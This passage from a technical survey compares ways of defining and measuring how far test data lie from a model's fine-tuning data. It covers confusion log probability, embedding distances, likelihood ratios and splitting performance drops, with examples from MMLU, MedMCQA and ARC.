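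To put a number on this similarity, they proposed the confusion log probability (CLP). The calculation starts with two labelled datasets, one in-distribution and one OOD. The researcher trains several classifiers on both datasets together, with the classes of both as possible answers, and gives them OOD images that they have not seen before. For each image x, the researcher averages the probability that the N classifiers assign to each class k:

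c_k(x) = (1/N) · Σ_j p_j(k | x)

The CLP of a set D of OOD images adds up this probability over the in-distribution classes C_in, averages it over the images and takes the logarithm:

CLP = log[ (1/|D|) · Σ_{x in D} Σ_{k in C_in} c_k(x) ]

A CLP close to zero means that the classifiers often mistake OOD images for known classes, so the data is near. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, leopard photos had a CLP of −1.93. If the logarithm is natural, the classifiers gave about 15% of the probability to CIFAR-10 classes, which include cats and dogs. Oak trees had a CLP of −5.34, which corresponds to about 0.5%.

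CLP is asymmetric because it measures how often OOD images look like known classes, but not the reverse. It also differs from a deployed model's confusion because its classifiers are trained on labelled examples of the OOD classes. A model trained without such examples can make mistakes that are weak evidence of similarity. *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an airplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

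Winkens and colleagues did not set a cut-off between near and far. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, chose 6.5, ignoring the minus sign. A pair of datasets was far if its whole range of CLP values lay beyond 6.5, near if the whole range lay below it, and both if the range crossed it. They write that they picked the values by hand so as to separate their datasets. The two teams applied their labels to some of the same pairs:

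| In-distribution → OOD | Winkens and colleagues | Keshtmand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6, near | −7.74 to −4.94, near and far |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8, near and far | −4.80 to −3.53, near |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN (photos of house numbers) | −12.1 to −7.6, far | −7.25 to −6.27, far |

The two CIFAR pairs have opposite labels, and a change in the formula probably explains much of this. Winkens and colleagues computed one value for each OOD class by summing its confusion with all the known classes, while Keshtmand and colleagues computed a separate value for each known class. With 100 known classes instead of 10, each receives a smaller share of the probability, which makes CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 look farther. Keshtmand and colleagues also call the SVHN pair far, although its range crosses 6.5 and their own rule would make it both near and far.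 A CLP cut-off from one study therefore means little in another.

### Human judgment and the size of the drop

Most near and far labels for text datasets rest on someone's judgment. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) notes that a mathematical characterization of OOD data in natural language "remains elusive". *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) calls data near if it comes from the same domain as the training data but has different classes, and far if it comes from a different domain. It gives no formula for the boundary between domains. The choice of ARC and MMLU for the 2023 Laplace-LoRA experiment was also a matter of judgment, though it involved no new classes. A person can consider meaning, which a word count can't, but the label alone doesn't show whether that person was thinking about topic or school level.

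The size of the drop in performance is less often a stated definition than an informal check. Valdenegro-Toro, for example, suggests making predictions on the OOD dataset to confirm that accuracy is very low. As a definition, it would call a target far when

drop = score on source − score on target

is large. This is simple to measure and relates directly to what a user cares about. But Arora and colleagues' results show that the drop can be a poor guide to how different two datasets are. The perplexity detector separated Yelp from SST-2 almost perfectly, and accuracy still rose slightly. The order of a pair matters too, since accuracy fell by 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE and rose by 6.9 points from RTE to SNLI. A target that is simply easier than the source will have a negative drop, as ARC-Easy did for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA.

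### Four exam cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on the same cases. Suppose one researcher fine-tunes a model on OpenBookQA and tests it on ARC or on the law subjects in MMLU. Another fine-tunes a model on a medical exam and tests it on MMLU anatomy. A third fine-tunes a model on English questions and tests it on translations of similar questions, with the answer options in the same order.

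| Criterion | OpenBookQA → ARC | OpenBookQA → MMLU law | Medical exam → MMLU anatomy | English → translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of shift, with answer letters as classes | Not OOD | Not OOD | Not OOD | Not OOD |
| Kind of shift, with topics as classes | Mostly not OOD | Near or far, depending on style | Mostly not OOD | Not OOD |
| Detectability from the text | Possibly far | Far | Depends on style | Far |
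| CLP, with answer letters as classes | Nearest possible | Nearest possible | Nearest possible | Nearest possible |
| Human judgment | Near | Far | Near | Near by topic, far by language |
| Drop in score | Small for ARC-Easy, larger for ARC-Challenge | Large | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The drops for ARC and law come from the 2023 experiment with Llama-2-7B. The other verdicts are deductions from the definitions, not measurements.

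OpenOOD's definition does not work for MMLU subjects because every question has the same four labels. A law question whose answer is B formally belongs to a class the model saw in training. No target has a new class, so under this definition none has a semantic shift or counts as OOD.

CLP fails for the same reason. Its classifiers assign probabilities to the classes of both datasets, but these are only A, B, C and D. All the probability goes to known classes, so CLP is log 1 = 0, the nearest possible value, for every target. Keshtmand and colleagues' version would give about −1.4 for each letter if the classifiers predicted the four letters equally often, which is still well on the near side of 6.5.

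Under Arora and colleagues' split, moving from science to law is a background shift if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Knowing that a question is about contracts then gives no clue as to whether the answer is A or D, so topic is independent of the label and counts as a background feature. Arora and colleagues similarly classed the move between SNLI, MNLI and RTE as mainly a background shift, because these datasets draw on different genres and domains but ask much the same kind of question. Yet the assumption of independent features is hard to defend for law, where the word "consideration" indicates the topic and may also decide which option is correct.

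If a researcher instead used topics as the classes, law would be a new class for a model fine-tuned on school science. Under OpenOOD's definition, law would be near if its questions looked like those in OpenBookQA and far if their style was obviously different. The law group contains both kinds, since many professional law questions describe a long legal dispute, while jurisprudence questions tend to be short. So the law group could be partly near, although the 2023 experiment used it as a larger shift.

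The criteria differ most on translated questions. Translation changes only the surface of the text and keeps the topic, level and correct letters the same. By kind of shift, the translated questions are not OOD, and Mukhoti and colleagues would call them shifted. Almost any detector that takes the text as input would pick up the new language and classify them as far. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, a corporate research lab, gives Hungarian text sent to a classifier trained on English restaurant reviews as an example of input that a system should reject. That advice suits a classifier trained only on English, but a multilingual model might answer questions in Hungarian about as well as the English ones, so the drop in accuracy could be small.

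ARC might count as far from OpenBookQA if distance is measured by how easily a detector can separate the two, although almost any reader would judge them near. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting classifier on examples from both datasets in each pair. It separated SST-2 from IMDB with an AUROC of 100, although both contain film reviews, perhaps because IMDB reviews are much longer. Crowd workers wrote OpenBookQA's questions, while ARC's come from school tests, and the differences in phrasing might let a detector separate these two as well.

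Most people would call anatomy near for a model fine-tuned on a medical exam, but a detector might flag anatomy questions because their style is different. Medical exam questions often describe a patient first, while anatomy questions are usually brief.

### When the drop defines the distance

Labeling datasets by the drop in score also leads to circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher tests a model on many datasets, calls the ones with the lowest scores "far", and then reports that performance falls as distance grows. The labeling guarantees this result, even if the low scores came from harder questions, errors in the answer key or chance.

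When slices are small, chance alone can produce large differences between their scores. If a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of 57 slices of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of five points, and the lowest would typically be below 40%. A researcher who called that slice far would be mistaking a chance drop of more than ten points for the effect of a shift. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the model would probably score about 50%.

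The published experiments are not necessarily circular. A drop in accuracy is circular evidence for a label only when the drop was also the reason for the label. If researchers choose law for its topic before running the model, the drop is a real finding, whatever its cause. Nothing in the 2023 Laplace-LoRA paper indicates that Yang and colleagues chose their four MMLU groups for their low scores.

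Defining near as hard to detect carries a similar risk, because detectors then do worse on near data by definition. Winkens and colleagues avoided most of this problem by calculating CLP with separate classifiers. Their detector had an AUROC of 78.3 on CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, which is near by CLP, and 99.5 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, which is far. These results could have contradicted the CLP values, so the agreement is evidence that CLP tracks how hard detection is.

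A defender of labels based on the drop could reply that many researchers only want a stress test. To check whether a model becomes less confident when it is often wrong, an engineer can use any dataset on which it is often wrong. Laplace-LoRA's lower ECE on the law group is useful to know whether Llama-2-7B finds law hard because it is far from OpenBookQA or because the subject itself is difficult.

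The reply works for that purpose if the researcher chooses the datasets using one set of questions and compares methods on another. Otherwise, some slices will be chosen only because standard LoRA was unlucky on them, and a new method will look better partly by chance. But for a stress test, "hard for this model" describes such a dataset more accurately than "far", which suggests that the results will apply to other material unlike the fine-tuning set.

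## Measuring how far a subject lies from the fine-tuning data

Researchers can avoid circular labels by measuring how much a target's questions differ from the fine-tuning questions before looking at any test scores. They can compare the words in the two sets, the vectors a model computes from them, or the probabilities it assigns to them. These measures often disagree. Even with vectors alone, the same MMLU subject can look unfamiliar or unusually typical depending on which part of the model supplies them.

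### Shared words

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Let A be the set of distinct n-grams in the fine-tuning data and B the set in the target. Two common formulas are:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

overlap rate = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose the fine-tuning text is "which metal conducts heat" and the target text is "which metal conducts electricity well". They share three of their six distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Three of the target's five words also occur in the fine-tuning text, so the overlap rate is 3/5, or 0.6. For two-word sequences, the Jaccard similarity is 2/5, or 0.4, and the overlap rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Large datasets contain more distinct n-grams than small ones, so a fair comparison needs samples of similar size.

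In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used Jaccard similarity to support their near and far labels. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles with short summaries. They labeled two other news datasets near and three datasets of online stories and conversations far. For each dataset, they took the geometric mean of the similarities for runs of one to four words. Similarity to the XSum training data was 6.2% and 5.3% for the near datasets and between 1.2% and 2.8% for the far ones. Held-out XSum articles reached only 7.3%, so a low figure is hard to interpret without this baseline.

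Word counts don't capture synonyms or ambiguity. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have no words in common, while "cell" could come from a question about biology or prisons.

### Distances between embeddings

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Researchers often average the last layer's vectors over all the tokens in a text to get a single vector z, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, even if they use different words. But averaging can hide differences. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates a case where averaged embeddings can't separate shifted texts from familiar ones.

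The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new question's embedding to the k-th closest embedding in the fine-tuning set, z₍ₖ₎:

d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Researchers usually scale all embeddings to the same length first. This measure works even if the fine-tuning questions form several separate clusters, but it requires choosing k.

The Mahalanobis distance treats the fine-tuning embeddings as a single cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

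MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Strictly, this is a squared distance, but omitting the square root doesn't change the ranking. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the fine-tuning data vary more.

Here is an example with two-number embeddings. Suppose the mean is (0, 0), each number has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3, so the two tend to rise and fall together. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes:

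MD = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances differ because only (2, 2) follows the pattern in the data. The distance is 8/7, or 1.14, for (2, 2) and 8 for (2, −2).

Some texts are unusual by almost any standard, perhaps because they contain odd symbols. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a background corpus, a broad collection of text with its own mean and covariance:

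RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose the background also has a mean of (0, 0), but each number has a variance of 8 and their covariance is zero, so MD₀ = (a² + b²) / 8:

| Point | Mahalanobis | Background | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| (2, −2) | 8.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| (6, 6) | 10.29 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

The point (6, 6) is the farthest by plain distance. But it is also far from the background, so subtracting the background distance removes most of its distance, and (2, −2) becomes the farthest.

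### News, conversations and legal text

Ren and colleagues tested these distances on their summarization model, using C4, a large collection of web pages, as the background. They also trained a simple classifier to tell XSum embeddings from C4 embeddings. The table gives the AUROC for separating each target from held-out XSum articles. Perplexity is measured on the summaries the model wrote, and the other columns use the articles' embeddings.

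| Target | Label | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Near | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Newsroom | Near | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit TIFU (stories) | Far | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ForumSum (forum threads) | Far | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| SAMSum (chats) | Far | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

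Perplexity failed on CNN/DailyMail, with an AUROC of 0.424. So the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of these articles than in its summaries of BBC articles, even though some of its CNN/DailyMail summaries consisted only of "All images are copyrighted."

The classifier was the best detector on CNN/DailyMail, but its scores for the near and far sets largely overlapped. Relative Mahalanobis distance detected CNN/DailyMail less reliably but placed both news collections between XSum and the far sets. A good detector is therefore not always a good measure of distance. AUROC is also a poor measure of distance for the far sets, because it is close to 1 for all of them.

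In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate English into French and tested it on text from other fields. None of their nine scores separated legal texts from held-out text from the training source, and the highest AUROC was 0.511. About 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out text. The model also translated the legal texts better than any other set, averaging 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality score, compared with 0.674 for the held-out text.

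A field's name is a poor guide to its distance from the fine-tuning data. Ren and colleagues' legal texts were close to their translation data, while law questions from MMLU were among the easiest to separate from a set of medical questions.

### MMLU subjects and a medical exam

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions in 21 subjects from Indian medical entrance exams. Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these questions with LoRA and measured how easily they could separate MMLU subjects from MedMCQA's test set. They chose the near and far labels by topic:

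- **Near:** anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology.
- **Far:** abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics, college chemistry, college computer science, computer security, international law and professional law.

Salimbeni and colleagues compared two embeddings. The first was the usual average of the last layer's vectors, with 4,096 numbers. For the second, they joined the short vectors that LoRA's matrix A produces at two places in each of the model's 32 layers and averaged over the tokens. At rank 16, this gives 32 × 2 × 16 = 1,024 numbers, although the paper prints the product as 2,048.

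They reported separate AUROCs for five subjects:

| MMLU subject | Label | Perplexity | Last layer, nearest neighbour | Last layer, Mahalanobis | LoRA, nearest neighbour | LoRA, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Near | 0.383 | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| Clinical knowledge | Near | 0.651 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.819 | 0.814 |
| College biology | Near | 0.654 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
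| Computer science | Far | 0.587 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Professional law | Far | 0.712 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

With last-layer embeddings, anatomy and clinical knowledge scored below 0.5, so their questions tended to look more typical of the fine-tuning data than MedMCQA's own test questions did. Both subjects scored well above 0.5 when LoRA embeddings were used with the same model and questions, so the change came entirely from the choice of embedding. Law and computer science were easy to separate with either embedding.

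Chance can't explain the anatomy result. With at least 100 questions in a slice, the standard error of an AUROC is at most about 0.05, so anatomy's 0.312 is roughly four standard errors below 0.5. The 0.428 for clinical knowledge is less clearly below 0.5.

Salimbeni and colleagues also tested relative Mahalanobis distance, using questions about biomedical research as the background, but several of those figures may be unreliable. With last-layer embeddings, they report 0.998, 0.997 and 0.999 for biology, computer science and law. Ren and colleagues report the same three relative-distance figures, in the same order, for Reddit TIFU, ForumSum and SAMSum. The LoRA figure for clinical knowledge, 0.828, also equals Ren and colleagues' figure for CNN/DailyMail. The three scores near 1 could match by coincidence, but 0.998 for biology is far above the other distance results for that subject. The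 nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis results are safer evidence and agree closely with each other.

It isn't clear why the LoRA embeddings worked better. They use vectors from all 32 layers, while the other embedding uses only the last, so the improvement may come from the earlier layers and have little to do with fine-tuning. Salimbeni and colleagues could have tested this by taking the same vectors from untrained LoRA matrices.

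Distances also change during fine-tuning, so a published distance applies only to the checkpoint used to measure it. In another test, Salimbeni and colleagues compared embeddings of MedMCQA questions after 500 training steps with those from later checkpoints. The two became easier for the detector to tell apart as training continued, especially with LoRA embeddings.

### Why a shifted subject can look typical

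An AUROC below 0.5 may seem impossible for a subject that really is farther away. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, explains how it can happen by splitting a group's average Mahalanobis distance into two parts:

average MD = distance of the group's centre from μ + spread around that centre

The spread is the trace of Σ⁻¹C, where C is the group's own covariance matrix. In the two-number example, the fine-tuning data are centred on μ and have a spread of 2, so their average distance is 2. A target group centred on (1, 1), with half the variance of the fine-tuning data in every direction, has its centre 0.29 away and a spread of 1, so its average distance is 1.29. The target questions are closer to μ on average, even though their centre is farther away, because they form a tighter cluster.

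Saghir found this pattern in several sets of online text. In one, the detector used ordinary posts as the reference and should have ranked hateful posts as more distant, but it tended to rank them as closer (AUROC 0.444). A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain information that helps separate the two.

Anatomy could be a similar case because it is a single subject, while MedMCQA covers 21. This is a guess, because Salimbeni and colleagues don't report how widely each subject's embeddings were spread.

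Another possibility is that anatomy is not really a new subject for this model. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 259 anatomy questions among 6,150 from MedMCQA, or about 4%. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested one detector on flagging memos as unfamiliar, although the document classifier behind it had trained on memos. Its AUROC was 0.326, and rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier. A similar effect could occur here even if MMLU's anatomy questions aren't in MedMCQA, since the fine-tuning set already covers the topic. The low AUROC for anatomy may then be a fair result, because anatomy would not be OOD by topic.

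The LoRA embeddings still separated anatomy from MedMCQA fairly well, perhaps because the questions differ in style or length. In Saghir's tests, one detector's AUROC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after he matched the normal and spam messages by length. Salimbeni and colleagues do not describe any such matching, and professional law questions tend to be long. Some of law's apparent distance may therefore come from the length of its questions rather than their subject matter.

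### Other detectors on the same subjects

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) followed the same design in *LoRA-BAM* with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 100 questions from each subject. Their own detector sorts the fine-tuning embeddings into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and flags any question whose embedding falls outside every box. They also tried a form of fine-tuning that pulls the embeddings of paraphrased questions closer together. For each detector in the table, they set the threshold so that about 95% of in-distribution questions would pass. The table shows the percentage of each subject's questions that each detector flagged.

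| MMLU subject | Label | Mahalanobis, ordinary fine-tuning | Mahalanobis, paraphrase fine-tuning | Boxes, paraphrase fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Near | 24 | 25 | 55 |
| Biology | Near | 52 | 49 | 58 |
| Nutrition | Near | 35 | 35 | 91 |
| Law | Far | 81 | 96 | 95 |
| Computer science | Far | 97 | 77 | 84 |

In both Mahalanobis columns, the detector flagged law and computer science more often than any near subject, which supports the split between near and far. But changing the fine-tuning reversed which of the two it flagged more often. The boxes flagged nutrition, a near subject, more often than computer science, by seven points. That gap could be chance, but the rise for nutrition from 35% to 91% between the two detectors is far too large to be.

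Anatomy was the least flagged subject in every column, so a few broad conclusions may hold across detectors. Finer rankings, such as whether nutrition is nearer than biology, depend heavily on the method.

### Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model

A language model also assigns a probability to a whole text, called its likelihood. Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that it is a mistake to call a text far because the fine-tuned model gives it a low likelihood, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The new data cluster where the training distribution is densest, so they have a higher average likelihood than the training data. Saghir's tight clusters produce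 low distances for the same reason.

Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing a text's probability under the distribution that produces OOD inputs with its probability under the in-distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that this likelihood ratio gives the best possible test when both distributions are known. In practice, the OOD distribution is unknown, so researchers need a stand-in. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea by fitting one normal distribution to the fine-tuning embeddings and another to background embeddings.

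Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the base model, before fine-tuning, as the stand-in:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

The log ratio is the base model's log-likelihood minus the fine-tuned model's. Suppose a medical question has a log-likelihood of −50 under the base model and −40 under a model fine-tuned on medical text, so its log ratio is −10. A shorter law question has a log-likelihood of −28 under the base model and −30 under the medical model, so its log ratio is 2. The medical model gives the law question a higher likelihood than the medical question, mainly because the law question has fewer tokens. The law question's higher log ratio correctly shows that it is less like the fine-tuning data.

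Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with plain likelihood. These are their AUROCs for Llama-2-7B:

| Fine-tuning data | Data to detect | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS (requests to an assistant) | Two kinds of request left out of fine-tuning | 0.912 | 0.993 |
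| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | Requests outside its categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Plain likelihood ranked SST-2 and RTE almost perfectly backwards because their texts are much shorter than newsgroup posts. The ratio did better on every set in the table except spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deliberate misspellings make spam unlike ordinary language, so the base model is a poor proxy for spam.

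The ratio was much less reliable on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, using school problems from GSM8K as the in-distribution set. The ratio calculated from the question text alone had an AUROC of 0.054 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.112 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions. The AUROCs rose to 0.716 and 0.688 when they had MetaMath answer each question first and calculated the ratio for that answer given the question.

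One example suggests why question text is a problem. For a typical mathematics problem about selling duck eggs, the base model gave the question a higher probability than MetaMath did, with a log ratio of about 74. The log ratios for two short factual questions were only about 12. A log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer question can score higher just by being longer.

This is a serious obstacle for MMLU. Models fine-tuned to answer with a letter usually learn to predict only the answer, so fine-tuning does not directly train them to assign higher probability to the question text. A one-letter answer is also too short to replace the full answers that helped with MetaMath. Researchers could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the question text and use it only to measure distance, but Zhang and colleagues did not test their method on MMLU.

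### Do these methods answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to any use of a supervised model's features to detect OOD inputs. The distance between embeddings can show whether the model represents an input in an unusual way. Li and colleagues argue that this is a different question from whether the input comes from another distribution, and that better distance formulas can't solve the problem.

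They identify two reasons for the gap. The first is that a model may never learn the features that would separate new inputs from familiar ones. They trained an image classifier to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training never required the model to tell dogs from cats, so its embeddings of the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

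Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. Li and colleagues kept only the embedding directions that best distinguished a particular OOD dataset from in-distribution data, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

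Both problems could affect MMLU subjects. Fine-tuning on medical questions doesn't require a model to represent the difference between two exam boards. The low last-layer figures for anatomy might also come from irrelevant features, since the LoRA embeddings did contain a usable difference.

These distances may work better for a language model than for Li and colleagues' classifier, because a language model learns far more from pretraining than the classifier learned from three classes of image. The near-perfect separation of law from medicine is consistent with this. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps, but even the largest image model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error on a difficult near-OOD task because some features were indistinguishable.

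Li and colleagues mainly address unknown inputs, but a researcher who labels MMLU subjects already has the questions and can train a classifier to test directly whether they differ from the fine-tuning data. The classifier will often find a difference, since Ren and colleagues' classifier separated even BBC articles from other news almost perfectly. Finding a difference doesn't show whether it is large or matters for the task.

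If law questions produce embeddings unlike those of the medical fine-tuning set, the distances still support the narrower claim that the model represents the two differently. The claim should name the layer, the checkpoint and the distance formula, because changing any of them can change the result.

Li and colleagues make a related argument about Bayesian methods. As the training data grow, a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its weights shrinks, even though OOD inputs still exist. This counts against using Laplace-LoRA as an OOD detector, but it doesn't undermine the lower ECE that Yang and colleagues reported on MMLU, because calibration was a separate goal.

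### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

Even a perfect OOD detector might not identify which answers are wrong. Salimbeni and colleagues tested this on MedMCQA and on their near and far groups, using AUROC to measure how well a score separated wrong answers from right ones. They also tried entropy, both alone and combined with distance. The entropy of the model's answer probabilities is high when the model is unsure.

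| Score | MedMCQA | Near subjects | Far subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.547 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| Last-layer distance and entropy | 0.582 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| LoRA distance and entropy | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.543 |

All results fell between 0.51 and 0.59, only slightly better than chance. Mahalanobis distance separated law and computer science from MedMCQA almost perfectly, but within the far group it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model's limited ability may be part of the reason, since no score can predict which guesses will happen to be right.

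Combining distance and entropy helped a little in most cases. The printed formula is puzzling because it adds entropy, which is high for uncertain answers, to a p-value that is high for typical questions. If the code does the same, the two terms offset each other, and a corrected version might do better.

Ren and colleagues similarly found that distance tracked summary quality better across datasets than within them. They asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets and compared the ratings with relative Mahalanobis distance, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. When they pooled all the summaries, articles farther from XSum tended to have worse summaries, with a τ of 0.336. Within any single dataset, τ was between −0.03 and 0.13, so most of the pooled correlation came from differences between datasets. Distances calculated from the summaries instead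 of the articles correlated more strongly with the ratings within the three shifted datasets, with τ between 0.18 and 0.31.

A large distance can indicate that an MMLU slice is unlike the fine-tuning data, but finding out how well the model handles the slice requires scoring its answers. A model fine-tuned on medical data may correctly answer an easy contract law question that is far from that data and miss a hard anatomy question that is close to it.

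## Separating distribution shift from harder questions

Llama-2-7B's accuracy falls from 78.7% on OpenBookQA to 37.4% on MMLU law, but part of that drop may reflect harder questions rather than distribution shift. If the target benchmark has its own training data, we can estimate how large that part is from the scores of a second model trained on that data. We can't estimate it from the distance between the two sets of questions.

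### Splitting the drop in two

Let A(X, Y) be the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on X and tested on Y, with S for the source and T for the target. Most papers on shift report only A(S, S) and A(S, T). The missing score is A(T, T), which comes from fine-tuning the same base model on the target's own training questions. Adding and subtracting it splits the total drop:

A(S, S) − A(S, T) = [A(S, S) − A(T, T)] + [A(T, T) − A(S, T)]

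total drop = difficulty gap + transfer cost

For the difficulty gap, each model takes a test that matches its own training, so a positive gap suggests that the target is harder. For the transfer cost, both models answer the same target questions and differ only in their fine-tuning data.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split and names four cases according to whether the total drop and the transfer cost are each positive or negative. Its example has three datasets, here called P, Q and R. Models fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset score 90 on P, 80 on Q and 70 on R.

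| Source → target | A(S, T) | Total drop | Difficulty gap | Transfer cost | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P → Q | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 | Classic |
| P → R | 75 | 15 | 20 | −5 | Observed |
| R → P | 85 | −15 | −20 | 5 | Unobserved |
| R → Q | 85 | −15 | −10 | −5 | No challenge |

Reporting only the total drop would make P → Q and P → R look equally damaging. But the model fine-tuned on P does better on R than a model fine-tuned on R itself, so the drop on R doesn't indicate a failure to transfer. For R → P, the total drop hides a real loss caused by the shift, because P is an easy target.

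Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models and seven language tasks. They found that a large total drop in performance often came from moving to a harder dataset, and that challenge sets, which consist of deliberately hard examples, exaggerate how badly models handle natural shifts. Their question-answering datasets were topics from a single benchmark, such as history and technology, which is similar to how researchers use MMLU subjects.

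Swapping source and target reverses the sign of the difficulty gap. If researchers fine-tune on each dataset in turn and test on all the others, the gaps cancel, so the average total drop equals the average drop caused by distribution shift. If they only test from an easy source to hard targets, the total drop includes the whole difficulty gap.

### ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy

The Laplace-LoRA paper allows this calculation for ARC, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. After 5,000 steps of standard LoRA, the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA scored 67.9% on ARC-Challenge, while the one fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge scored 66.3%. On ARC-Easy, the OpenBookQA model scored 77.7%, while the one fine-tuned on ARC-Easy scored 84.7%. Samplawski and colleagues published the figures needed to do the same calculation for two models.

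| Experiment | Target | Total drop | Difficulty gap | Transfer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, 5,000 steps | ARC-Challenge | 10.8 | 12.4 | −1.6 |
| | ARC-Easy | 1.0 | −6.0 | 7.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, validation-chosen checkpoint | ARC-Challenge | 9.7 | 12.8 | −3.1 |
| | ARC-Easy | 1.0 | −7.5 | 8.5 |
| Samplawski and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | ARC-Challenge | 13.05 | 12.37 | 0.68 |
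| | ARC-Easy | 6.94 | −4.44 | 11.38 |
| Samplawski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 1.37 | 2.72 | −1.35 |
| | ARC-Easy | −3.39 | −3.35 | −0.04 |

For Llama-2-7B, the total drop is a misleading measure of the effect of distribution shift on both targets. The drop is larger on ARC-Challenge, but nearly all of it comes from harder questions. The drop on ARC-Easy is much smaller, but only because easier questions offset most of the 7 to 11 points the model loses there when it is fine-tuned on OpenBookQA instead of ARC-Easy.

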